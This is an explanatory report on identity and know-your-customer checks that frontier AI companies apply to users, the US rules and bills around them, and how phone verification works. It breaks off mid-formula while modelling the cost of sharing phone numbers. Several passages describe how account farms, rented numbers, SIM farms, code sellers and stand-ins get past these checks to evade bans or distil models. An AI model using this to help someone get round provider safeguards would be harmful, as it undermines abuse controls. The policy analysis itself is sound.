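# Identity checks for access to frontier AI, and the market in phone numbers and accounts used to pass them

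## What identity checks AI companies use, and why

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a procedure, taken from banking, that a company uses to establish who its customer is before or while serving them. AI companies now run such checks on some of the people and firms that use their frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all run them in some form. Some checks require only a code sent to a mobile phone, while others require a passport and a live selfie. A market has formed around the checks, in which sellers offer rented phone numbers, accounts registered in bulk, and people who will pass an identity check for someone else.

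*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by Helton, compares Anthropic's vetting of security researchers with the three parts of know-your-customer checks in banking. A bank verifies a customer's identity before opening an account, works out what normal activity looks like for that customer so that it can spot abnormal activity, and reviews higher-risk customers in more depth and keeps monitoring them. In Helton's comparison, Anthropic similarly ties a researcher's account to a named person and organisation, automatically blocks requests that look malicious, and applies extra scrutiny to offensive security work.

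The parallel with banks is weakest at the first step, identifying the customer. Laws against money laundering require a bank to identify all its customers, whereas an AI company asks only a minority for a document, and its legal duties are much less settled. Someone who lends out a bank account also puts their own money at risk, and a transfer leaves a record at the next bank. A model's output is text, which an account holder can copy to anyone. Customers can also use an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, so one account can serve many people whom the AI company has never checked. The name on an AI account is therefore a less reliable guide to who is using it than the name on a bank account.

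### Why a company wants to know who holds an account

The most obvious reason for identity checks is to enforce bans. Without a check, a banned person can open a new account within minutes. How much a check hinders them depends on how hard it is to get another of whatever the company asks for. Email addresses are free, phone numbers are cheap, and most people have only one or two passports.

Companies also use identity checks to enforce limits on free usage. A company pays for the computing behind every free request, so it limits how much each account gets, but a person with a hundred accounts gets a hundred allowances. When OpenAI began checking organisations in 2025, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed better enforcement of usage limits as a likely motive. The analysts also expected OpenAI to want to link real names to prompts that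 slip past a model's safeguards, such as a request for help with a terrorist attack. They also listed concerns about intellectual property theft and developers in hostile countries. These were an outside firm's guesses, but the companies' later statements support several of them.

In computer security, companies also use identity as a proxy for intent, which they cannot observe. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone about to fix the code or someone about to attack it. Refusing all such requests hinders defenders and answering them all helps attackers, so OpenAI chose to answer more of them for people it had vetted.

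AI companies also refuse to serve some customers at all. Anthropic has long refused to sell in certain regions, including China, but it found that companies from those regions kept getting access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations that such regions control through ownership, wherever they operate, including any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that the law in such regions can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. It also worried about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

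Anthropic began restricting access based on who owns a customer as well as where the customer is. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the move as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, though Anthropic's terms already excluded the country. Ownership is much harder to check than location. A phone prefix or an internet address at least suggests a country, but nothing on a payment card or a passport shows who a company's shareholders are.

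### The checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What passing it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Control of an inbox | Almost everything, since inboxes are free |
| Phone verification | Ability to read a code sent to a given mobile number | Whether the number is the user's own |
| Payment card and billing address | Ability to pay | Whether the payer is the user |
| Verified organisation | A registered legal entity and a person acting for it | Who ultimately owns it, and who uses the account |
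| Document and selfie check | A legal identity, and the holder's presence at that moment | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Vetted programme | An identity plus a purpose that the company has reviewed | Whether use stays within that purpose |

An email address mainly gives the company a way to contact the user. Phone verification is the first check that relies on something scarce, and companies limit how many accounts each number can verify. Anthropic allows at most three Claude accounts per number, and OpenAI has its own limits.

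Google relies heavily on the Google account that a developer already has. It offers the Gemini API and AI Studio, its workbench for developers, only in listed countries and only to adults, and it may hold back access until the user has verified their age on that account. Developers face further checks when an automated system restricts their project. In September 2026, the advice in *Request for Manual Review*, a thread on Google's developer forum, was to verify age and phone number and turn on two-step verification, which adds a second proof at sign-in. If that failed, the developer could buy prepaid credit or attach a billing account, but would then lose the free allowance. In another thread, *403 PERMISSION_DENIED*, the developer san_okaji wanted only the free service and was told that automated verification controls applied to the project and that a billing account might restore it.

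Payment in these cases works as a weak identity check. A working card shows that a bank has accepted someone as a customer, and the AI company relies on the bank's judgement without learning much about the person. It is unclear whether Google also examines documents for ordinary developers. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, one user described an identity verification running alongside a switch to prepaid billing, but this is a single complaint, and the verification may have been for the payment account.

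Age checks give an AI company much less information about a user than identity checks do, though the two can look alike to the user. When Anthropic suspects that a Claude user is under 18, it disables the account and offers a check by an outside firm, Yoti, which can estimate age from a selfie or read a document. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* states that Yoti deletes the images once it has checked the age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. Anthropic therefore cannot use the result to trace anyone or enforce a ban.

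### Verified organisations

OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization status in April 2025 as the way to get access to its advanced models on the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that verification required a valid government identity document from a country that OpenAI's API supports, and that each document could verify only one organisation. A firm with two hundred developers could therefore qualify with one person's passport. Litan, an analyst, told IT Brew (2025) that the method was simpler than Microsoft's, which connects to a company's own sign-in system, and that it verified organisations rather than their individual users.

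OpenAI has since split the procedure into business verification and identity verification, and may require one or both depending on the product. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an organisation seeking business verification must give its legal name and address, describe what it does and, if requested, provide a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and run a risk screening. Identity verification requires an original physical document and sometimes a selfie. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more can lead to blocked access. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, so the check restricts only the upper tier of products.

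Anthropic now verifies businesses too. It asks for a legal name, an address and a registration number, along with a photo ID from the person applying. The registration number helps Anthropic apply its ownership rule because it leads to an entry in a public register. However, an indirect owner may be several companies further up the ownership chain, in a country whose registers are closed.

### Government documents and live selfies

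In a document and selfie check, a company compares a government identity document with a live image of the person holding it. Anthropic introduced one for Claude in April 2026, using an outside provider, Persona. The check includes liveness detection, software that looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or recording. A spokesperson quoted in Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* said the check applied to a small number of cases where activity pointed to fraud or abuse.

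Anthropic has since expanded its privacy policy, which from 8 July 2026 lets it ask for an identity document, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. According to Techzine, the policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the change concerned a small subset of accounts that had been flagged but not banned, and that their holders could now appeal by proving who they were. Techzine suspected another motive. The US government had just blocked foreign users from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic might hope that being able to verify its users would help get the block lifted.

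By November 2026, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed three reasons a user might be asked to verify their identity: access to certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and other safety or compliance measures. That wording would allow far more checks than the spokespeople described. Anthropic has not put a number on "small", so nobody outside the company can say how often Claude users are asked to verify their identity.

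Anthropic requires a physical, government-issued photo ID, which the person must have in hand. It rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, presumably because a file is easier to copy or alter than a card. People still get past such checks, often with a willing stand-in. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can consult the records when needed, for example in an appeal. Users can still be banned after they pass. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on identity checks gave creating the account from an unsupported location as one possible reason.

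OpenAI similarly reserves the right to ask ordinary users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and it allows no exceptions (*Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*).

Neither company demands a document from everybody, probably because they would lose customers. Claude users objected to handing their data to Persona, partly because the investor Peter Thiel has a stake in it. The chat platform Discord had already dropped a plan to use Persona after its users protested. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* considered document checks normal for high-risk transactions, such as those in banking and healthcare, but disproportionate for a simple query. It warned that users might move to vendors without such checks or run models on their own machines.

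### Vetted programmes for sensitive work

The strongest checks apply where a company relaxes its safeguards. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Automated monitors for suspicious security work would sometimes flag legitimate researchers, so the pilot let vetted users past them. The scheme is now part of a larger product suite, Daybreak, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates its two current tiers, Blue and Red, to 10 August.

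OpenAI sets stricter requirements for its newer models. Under its terms at the end of November 2026, individuals can apply for Blue, which makes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer security requests. To get fewer refusals from the latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, customers need Red, which is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a separate approval on top of Red, and customers must connect from internet addresses registered in advance.

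An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass identity verification and own a hardware security key, a small device that stores a sign-in secret nobody can copy. The FIDO Alliance reported a deadline of 1 September for the key, while OpenAI's help page lists 1 October for existing members. The document check shows who applied but not who signs in later, a gap the key helps to close. The key protects well against a thief but less well against a holder who wants to share the account. Anyone who loses access because they lack a key must verify their identity again. OpenAI also withdrew access from some Blue members after finding a technical error in the verification process, and told them to reapply.

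Members may not resell access or pass other people's requests through it. However, OpenAI lets approved partners build the models into products for their own clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Besides identity checks, OpenAI lists account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations as controls for the programme. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the extra information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

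Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. API and Enterprise customers can apply for any tier, while independent researchers and customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans are limited to the one called Defense Access. Anthropic asks applicants to identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to the security controls that go with the tier.

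Google vets organisations and leaves it to them to identify the individual users. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers its cyber models to partners after a background check on their security history and ethical record. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams, may not share or sell it, and must keep track of which employees use it. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* puts the number of partners at more than 650.

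## The rules that require or encourage identity checks

US law does not generally require an AI company to find out who uses its models, so the phone, card and document checks that AI companies run are mostly their own choice. The law does forbid companies from dealing with certain people and firms, such as those under sanctions, and a company needs some idea of who its customers are to obey such a ban. The closest thing to a legal duty to check identity is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for cloud providers, which rent out computing power. The department does not appear to have finalized it.

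| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department cloud rule, January 2024 | Cloud providers verify their foreign customers | Proposed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Restricts some cloud services for Chinese AI developers | Legally in effect, but not enforced |
| White House memo, April 2026 | Government helps AI companies resist mass distillation | Policy, with no duty on companies |
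| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Barred foreign nationals from using them | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Government names, and may sanction, distillers and those who supply their accounts | Bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce could control remote access to chips and models | Bill |
| Phone, card and document checks on AI users | AI companies decide whom to check and how | Company policy |

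### Customers who rent computing power

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and many developers rent it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes that the US government require compute providers to run KYC schemes. Government and industry would agree on a compute threshold high enough to cover only frontier training, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need the capacity to run and enforce the scheme, and would have to get other countries to align with it.

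The proposal's main argument is that rented compute is easier to control than chips. An exporter has little control over a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut it off at any time. KYC could also close a loophole in export controls, since a developer who cannot buy restricted chips may still be able to rent them.

The Commerce Department's proposal began with a January 2021 executive order aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones after an attack. A second order, in October 2023, extended the effort to the training of AI models. To carry out both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that every US cloud provider run a written Customer Identification Program and require its foreign resellers to do the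 same.

A provider would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would have to verify the identity of foreign customers only, and could largely design its own methods for doing so. If the customer was a company, the checks would extend to its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25% of it. Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-controlled firms uses a much higher threshold, majority ownership. The bureau left out national identification numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary.

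The design has an obvious weakness, because providers would verify only foreign customers but would have to identify them from unverified information. A foreign customer who gave an American address and used an American card might never face the stricter check. The bureau seems to have seen the problem, because it asked for comments on whether the data would be enough to tell foreign and American customers apart.

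Cloud providers would also have to report certain AI training to the Commerce Department. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the duty would apply when a provider knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. Deliberately avoiding the facts would count as knowing. The proposal sets no size threshold for the model and leaves the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, who could base them on training compute. The Secretary could also restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers from a particular country, after finding a pattern of abuse.

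Providers would have had about a year to comply after a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a tracker of AI laws, lists the rule as not finalised, but it relies on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by a seller of identity checks, still treats the final rule as pending in 2026. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training.

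The Biden administration also tried to regulate cloud computing through export controls. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some advanced models. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the rule presumed that providing certain cloud services to Chinese AI developers would lead to unauthorised exports of these weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it has stopped enforcing it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on that policy, from which the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule remains legally in effect. Cloud providers must judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

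Some narrower duties apply. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that cloud services used to train or run models for Chinese-headquartered companies may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, the risk-data firm Kharon reported. The warning gives providers a reason to check their customers but doesn't specify how thoroughly. A January 2025 rule on advanced chips includes a KYC form, the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes, but that rule covers hardware and doesn't apply to people who use a model.

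### Customers who use a finished model

The Commerce proposal covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", such as rented compute, which can run almost any software. On a natural reading, that leaves out a chat window or a model's API, because a customer who pays for Claude or ChatGPT sends in text and gets text back, while the AI company or its cloud partner controls the computer. The proposal does cover proxy services, so it might reach some of the servers behind a relay, an intermediary that forwards customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The relay's accounts with the AI company would still fall outside the proposal.

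A compute threshold would also be a poor way to find suspicious users of a finished model. Training a frontier model produces one or a few very large bills for compute. But someone distilling a model can spread the requests over thousands of accounts, each no busier than an ordinary programmer's, and someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few good answers.

Existing export controls have a similar gap. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat cloud computing or API requests to a model as "controlled items". The government could put a relay on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. An American AI company would then have to screen for that relay and might be embarrassed if found serving it, but might still be allowed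 to answer its requests.

It is also unclear who would have to check users' identities. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share the customer's inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. CNAS also describes routing services that send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for the task. To the AI company, all of a router's customers can look like one customer. The router may know who they are but has no obligation to tell the AI company. A legal duty that applied only to AI companies would therefore miss many of the people who use their models.

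### The White House memo of April 2026

Distillation drew the government's attention to the users of finished models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported large distillation campaigns in February 2026. On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of executive departments a memo on the subject, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The office accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection.

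The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. It did not tell the companies to identify their customers. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) expected these steps to make some difference but not to stop Chinese labs, and compared them with two decades of ineffective American responses to intellectual property theft. He thought stricter chip controls would do more. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

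Help with coordination could still matter for identity checks, because a person banned by one AI company can sign up with another, which won't know about the ban unless the first company tells it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that uncertainty about antitrust law makes companies reluctant to share even narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. CNAS sees a second obstacle in the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. The Act has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights and property, but whether that exception covers routine sharing across an industry is unsettled.

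### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the government went from warning about foreign users to barring them from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening.

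In its first statement, Anthropic said only that it had to do this "to ensure compliance", and Fortune (2026) likewise attributed the shutdown to the scope of the order. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". By Anthropic's account, then, Americans lost access too because the company could not sort users by nationality, and the lack of notice contributed. With a few months' warning, the company might have been able to check some users and keep serving them.

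The explanation is plausible. Anthropic had introduced its document check only that April and had used it on few people. Many forms of government photo ID, including most American driving licences, do not state the holder's nationality. Business customers are harder to check because Anthropic knows the firm but usually not the employee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee or contractor could reach a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. To comply, the firm would have to know the nationality of everyone using these systems.

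The law firm called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order's legal basis was unclear. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House told the Commerce Secretary that they understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, the department's notice to a company that it needs a licence. They cited a provision on military-intelligence uses and asked what evidence there was of any such use. They also asked whether other developers should expect similar orders and what it would take to get this one lifted.

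The government loosened the order on 26 June by approving organisations instead of sorting individuals, in effect trusting those organisations to know who worked for them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions on an approved list, and their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate.

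On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. In exchange, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on model releases, and disclose malicious activity involving either model. Anthropic's own list adds early access for government testers and joint research. Neither list mentions identity or nationality checks. Some reports in June said Fable was already back with compulsory ID checks, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) corrected its own brief after finding that these reports were unsupported and the model was still offline.

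The episode still gives AI companies a reason to collect more identity data. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, and if it does, a company that knows its users' nationalities would not have to shut out all of them. Techzine suspected that the controls prompted Anthropic to expand its privacy policy. They may have, but the published terms of the settlement do not show it.

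### The voluntary pre-release framework

The other federal scheme of that summer is voluntary, at least in name. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Testing a model before release does not require anyone to identify the people who later use it.

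The government has also influenced who gets access first. It asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lawfare's article calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes expectations about customer checks.

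### Bills in Congress

The two main bills target people who misuse accounts, and neither contains a general requirement for AI companies to identify their customers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April 2026. Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and which were acting as "fraudulent account network providers". It would then publish a list of attackers. Officials would have to decide whether to add those identified to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets.

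The bill would also create a confidential channel for AI companies to report attacks voluntarily. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the bill's cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. That excludes what cloud and AI companies might spend on screening for listed parties. In June, Huizenga offered the whole bill as an amendment to a larger House bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

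The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, could affect ordinary users more. It would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items, which CNAS takes to include access through cloud services and model APIs. If access needs a licence, a company has to know enough about its customers to tell who needs one. The bill contains no identification duty, but it would let the department create one later. The House left it out of its annual defence bill in September 2025, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025), and in June 2026 CNAS was still urging Congress to enact it.

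### China, the EU and the UK

Unlike the United States, China already requires AI providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or an identity-card number, before letting them publish anything. The requirement comes from its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and sound and took effect in January 2023. Chinese operators register mobile numbers to named people, so a phone check there can reveal much more than it does in countries with anonymous SIM cards.

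The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to manage the risks of the most capable ones, but it does not require developers to verify users' identities. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that publish pornography, including some AI tools, to check users' ages, but the checks do not have to identify them.

### Arguments for and against a legal duty

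Supporters of a duty to check identity can argue that if every AI company had to check its customers, none would lose them to a less demanding competitor. CNAS argues that routing services have especially weak reasons to check, since they earn money from volume and would not suffer directly if a Chinese competitor copied an American model. Identity records would also help investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2024 proposal that foreign resellers, who may not track their customers' identities, make it harder to find out who is behind an attack.

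Many of the objections came up in 2021, when the Commerce Department first asked for comments on identifying cloud customers and received 21 comments. Providers at the time normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment, and most of those who commented on the burden expected it to be considerable. Some thought skilled attackers would get around the checks, and others warned that the threat of restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to providers outside the United States. Industry groups have since raised similar concerns about H.R. 8283, and Just Security, which supports the bill, considers them legitimate.

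The Bureau of Industry and Security defended its cloud proposal partly by noting that other industries already have KYC requirements, but the record in banking is discouraging. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole system of anti-money-laundering controls, including KYC, affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. His estimate leaves out criminals the checks deter, so it probably understates the benefit. It still suggests that universal checks can be very expensive for what they catch, even when banks face heavy penalties for neglecting them.

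Applying the same approach to every chatbot user would probably be a mistake. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and checking their passports would reveal no danger from nearly all of them. The case is stronger for resellers, routing services and the largest API customers, because there are far fewer of them, they can more easily bear the cost, and a single unverified account can serve thousands of people. CNAS recommends something similar for foreign routing services, which it would put on the Entity List if they lacked adequate KYC controls and had been used for distillation.

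## What a phone check proves and what it costs to pass

In a phone check, the user enters a number, and the company looks up what kind of number it is and sends it a code. Once the user types the code back, the company records the number against the account. The check takes a minute or two, and companies differ mainly in when they ask for it and which numbers they accept.

### When companies ask, and what they accept

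OpenAI does not generally ask for a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, it requires one when a user creates their first API key, the credential that lets software use the account, but not for later keys. It may also require one when a user opens Codex, its coding agent, in the ChatGPT desktop app. The Codex check seems to be new, since an earlier version of the page covered only the API. Both products let software send requests all day without a person typing, so account farms, which register or acquire accounts in bulk, probably have the most to gain from them.

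Every new Claude user must verify a phone number and cannot skip the step, according to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*. Google's *Verify your account* says that Google only "sometimes" asks for verification before a user creates an account or signs in.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it asks | First API key, sometimes Codex | Every new account | Sometimes |
| How the code arrives | Text message, or WhatsApp in 12 countries | Text message | Text message or voice call |
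| What it refuses | VoIP, landline and premium numbers | VoIP numbers, landlines, numbers created in apps, numbers from unsupported locations | Numbers from some carriers |
| Accounts per number | Three | Three | A limit it does not publish |

The most important restriction is on VoIP numbers, which work over the internet without a SIM card, so anyone can get them cheaply in bulk. OpenAI says it refuses VoIP, landline and premium numbers because they are often associated with fraud or abuse. Google, by contrast, will call a home landline.

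OpenAI's cap on reusing a phone number is a little confusing. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* says a number can only ever pass phone verification three times. But in one example in *Phone only signups*, a user has three accounts, only one of which has gone through phone verification, and OpenAI still won't let the number open a fourth. OpenAI may be distinguishing between using a number to verify an account and using it to create one. The current index to these help pages, *Phone verification*, still describes a three-account limit.

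### From the number to the code

The company first has to work out what kind of number the user has entered. OpenAI does not explain how it recognises a VoIP number, but firms that sell messaging services also sell lookups. Twilio's *Line Type Intelligence*, for example, takes a number and returns its carrier and type. It distinguishes a fixed VoIP number, which belongs to a physical device such as a home phone on a broadband line, from a non-fixed one, which a person can get online without any device. When Twilio (2025) introduced a way for customers to correct the results, it said the line type was occasionally wrong. An error can shut out an honest user or let a VoIP number through.

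Even a correct lookup identifies only the type of number. The SIM cards in a SIM farm, equipment that holds many SIM cards and receives or sends messages for all of them, have ordinary mobile numbers. The lookup therefore blocks the cheapest numbers and pushes account farms towards real SIM cards.

Companies can also reject a phone number because of suspicious activity from similar numbers. In *Paid for ChatGPT Plus, but I’m blocked from using Codex*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber reported that OpenAI would not send a code because of "suspicious behavior from phone numbers similar to yours". This is one user's account, but such a rule would make sense against SIM farms, whose operators may buy cards in batches with similar numbers. It would also block honest customers who bought cards from the same batch.

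If the number passes, the company sends the code. Anthropic's has six digits, the minimum set in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines. Under those guidelines, a code must be random, work only once and expire within ten minutes. These rules make a code hard to guess or reuse, but they cannot stop the person who receives it from reading it out to someone else.

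CyberScoop's *Here’s what Google is (and isn’t) planning with SMS account verification* reports that in some situations Google now shows new users a QR code to scan with their phone, and that in some cases the phone then sends a text to Google. The user then has no texted code to read out or forward. Someone who rents out numbers would need equipment that can send texts, such as a SIM farm, rather than a simple inbox that only receives them. Google also wants to avoid "traffic pumping", which can make phone checks expensive for the company that runs them. Fraudsters get the company to send masses of texts to numbers they control and earn money on each delivery.

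Finally, the company records the number. OpenAI does not let users change it afterwards (*How to change the phone number associated with your account*). Anthropic doesn't either, although its support team can unlink a number from an account so that the owner can verify another. This makes the cap easier to enforce, because users can't free a place under it by swapping the number on a verified account. It also causes trouble for people who change their number. In another forum thread, *Codex sign-in asks for phone verification on paid account*, a paying customer could not open Codex because OpenAI wanted to verify a number that no longer existed and would not replace it.

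### What a returned code proves

NIST treats a returned code as evidence that the person signing in controls a particular device. At sign-up it proves slightly less, only that someone could read a message sent to that number at that moment and that the code reached the person opening the account. The person who read the message and the person opening the account may be the same person, two friends, or a code seller and a customer. A code seller is a service that rents out a number just long enough to receive one code.

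The check does not establish who that person is. The mobile carrier may know, since 157 governments required some proof of identity to buy a SIM card as of early 2021, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. But the AI company does not receive the carrier's records with the code. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, notes in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* that customers in several countries can activate a prepaid SIM anonymously, so even the carrier may not know who they are. Prepaid plans made up 72% of mobile subscriptions worldwide at the end of 2020.

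A code also doesn't show where someone is. Anthropic requires users to be physically in a supported location and to have a number from one, but the prefix only shows which country's numbering plan the number belongs to. A SIM card works abroad, and whoever receives a code can forward it anywhere in a chat message. Google says in *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* that the number need not be associated with the account, and suggests borrowing one from a friend or relative if the user's own doesn't work.

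A passed phone check also becomes weaker evidence of identity over time, because numbers change hands. *Security policy audits* (Narayanan and Lee, 2022) reports that Americans give up 35 million phone numbers a year, which carriers then reassign. The researchers sampled 259 numbers that two large carriers were offering to new subscribers and found 171 still tied to existing accounts at popular websites. A number can also be transferred without its owner's consent. The researchers called five US prepaid carriers and tried to move their own numbers to new SIM cards by posing as a customer with poor proof of identity, and 39 of 50 attempts succeeded.

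Recycled numbers create a second problem for an AI company, because accounts verified by a number's previous holder still count toward the new subscriber's limit. OpenAI acknowledges that this can lock out an innocent person and that it had no workaround, though it hoped to fix the problem in 2025. The user who opened the Codex sign-in thread had a number that had reached its account limit, didn't know which accounts had used it, and wondered whether the number had previously belonged to someone else.

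Carriers hold some of the missing information. CAMARA's *Number Recycling* describes a service, still in development, that would let a company ask a carrier whether a number has changed subscriber since a given date. GSMA lists related services that report how long a subscriber has held a number and whether it has moved to a different device in the last 30 days. An ordinary code check doesn't distinguish a number someone has held for six years from one activated last week, although the older number is better evidence of a real customer.

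NIST and the AI companies disagree about VoIP numbers because they have different uses for phone checks in mind. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the current guidelines dropped an earlier ban on sending codes to VoIP numbers. NIST is concerned with sign-in, where the check is meant to confirm that the person returning is the one who registered, and a VoIP number works about as well for that as a mobile one. At sign-up, an AI company mostly wants the number to be hard to get in bulk. Phone verification serves less to check identity than to add a small cost to each account, so its value depends on how much an account farm actually pays.

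### What the check costs when accounts share a number

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) models the price of passing a phone check. Many online services try to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, by requiring something costly for each account. But one phone number can verify several accounts, so an account farm may pay for the number once and reuse it.

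In the simplest version of the model, a number costs K and can serve at most m accounts. Each account also has a cost c that it cannot share with others, such as the price of an email address. If someone wants g accounts and buys a separate number for each, the total is

g(K + c).

If they fill each number to its limit before buying another, it is

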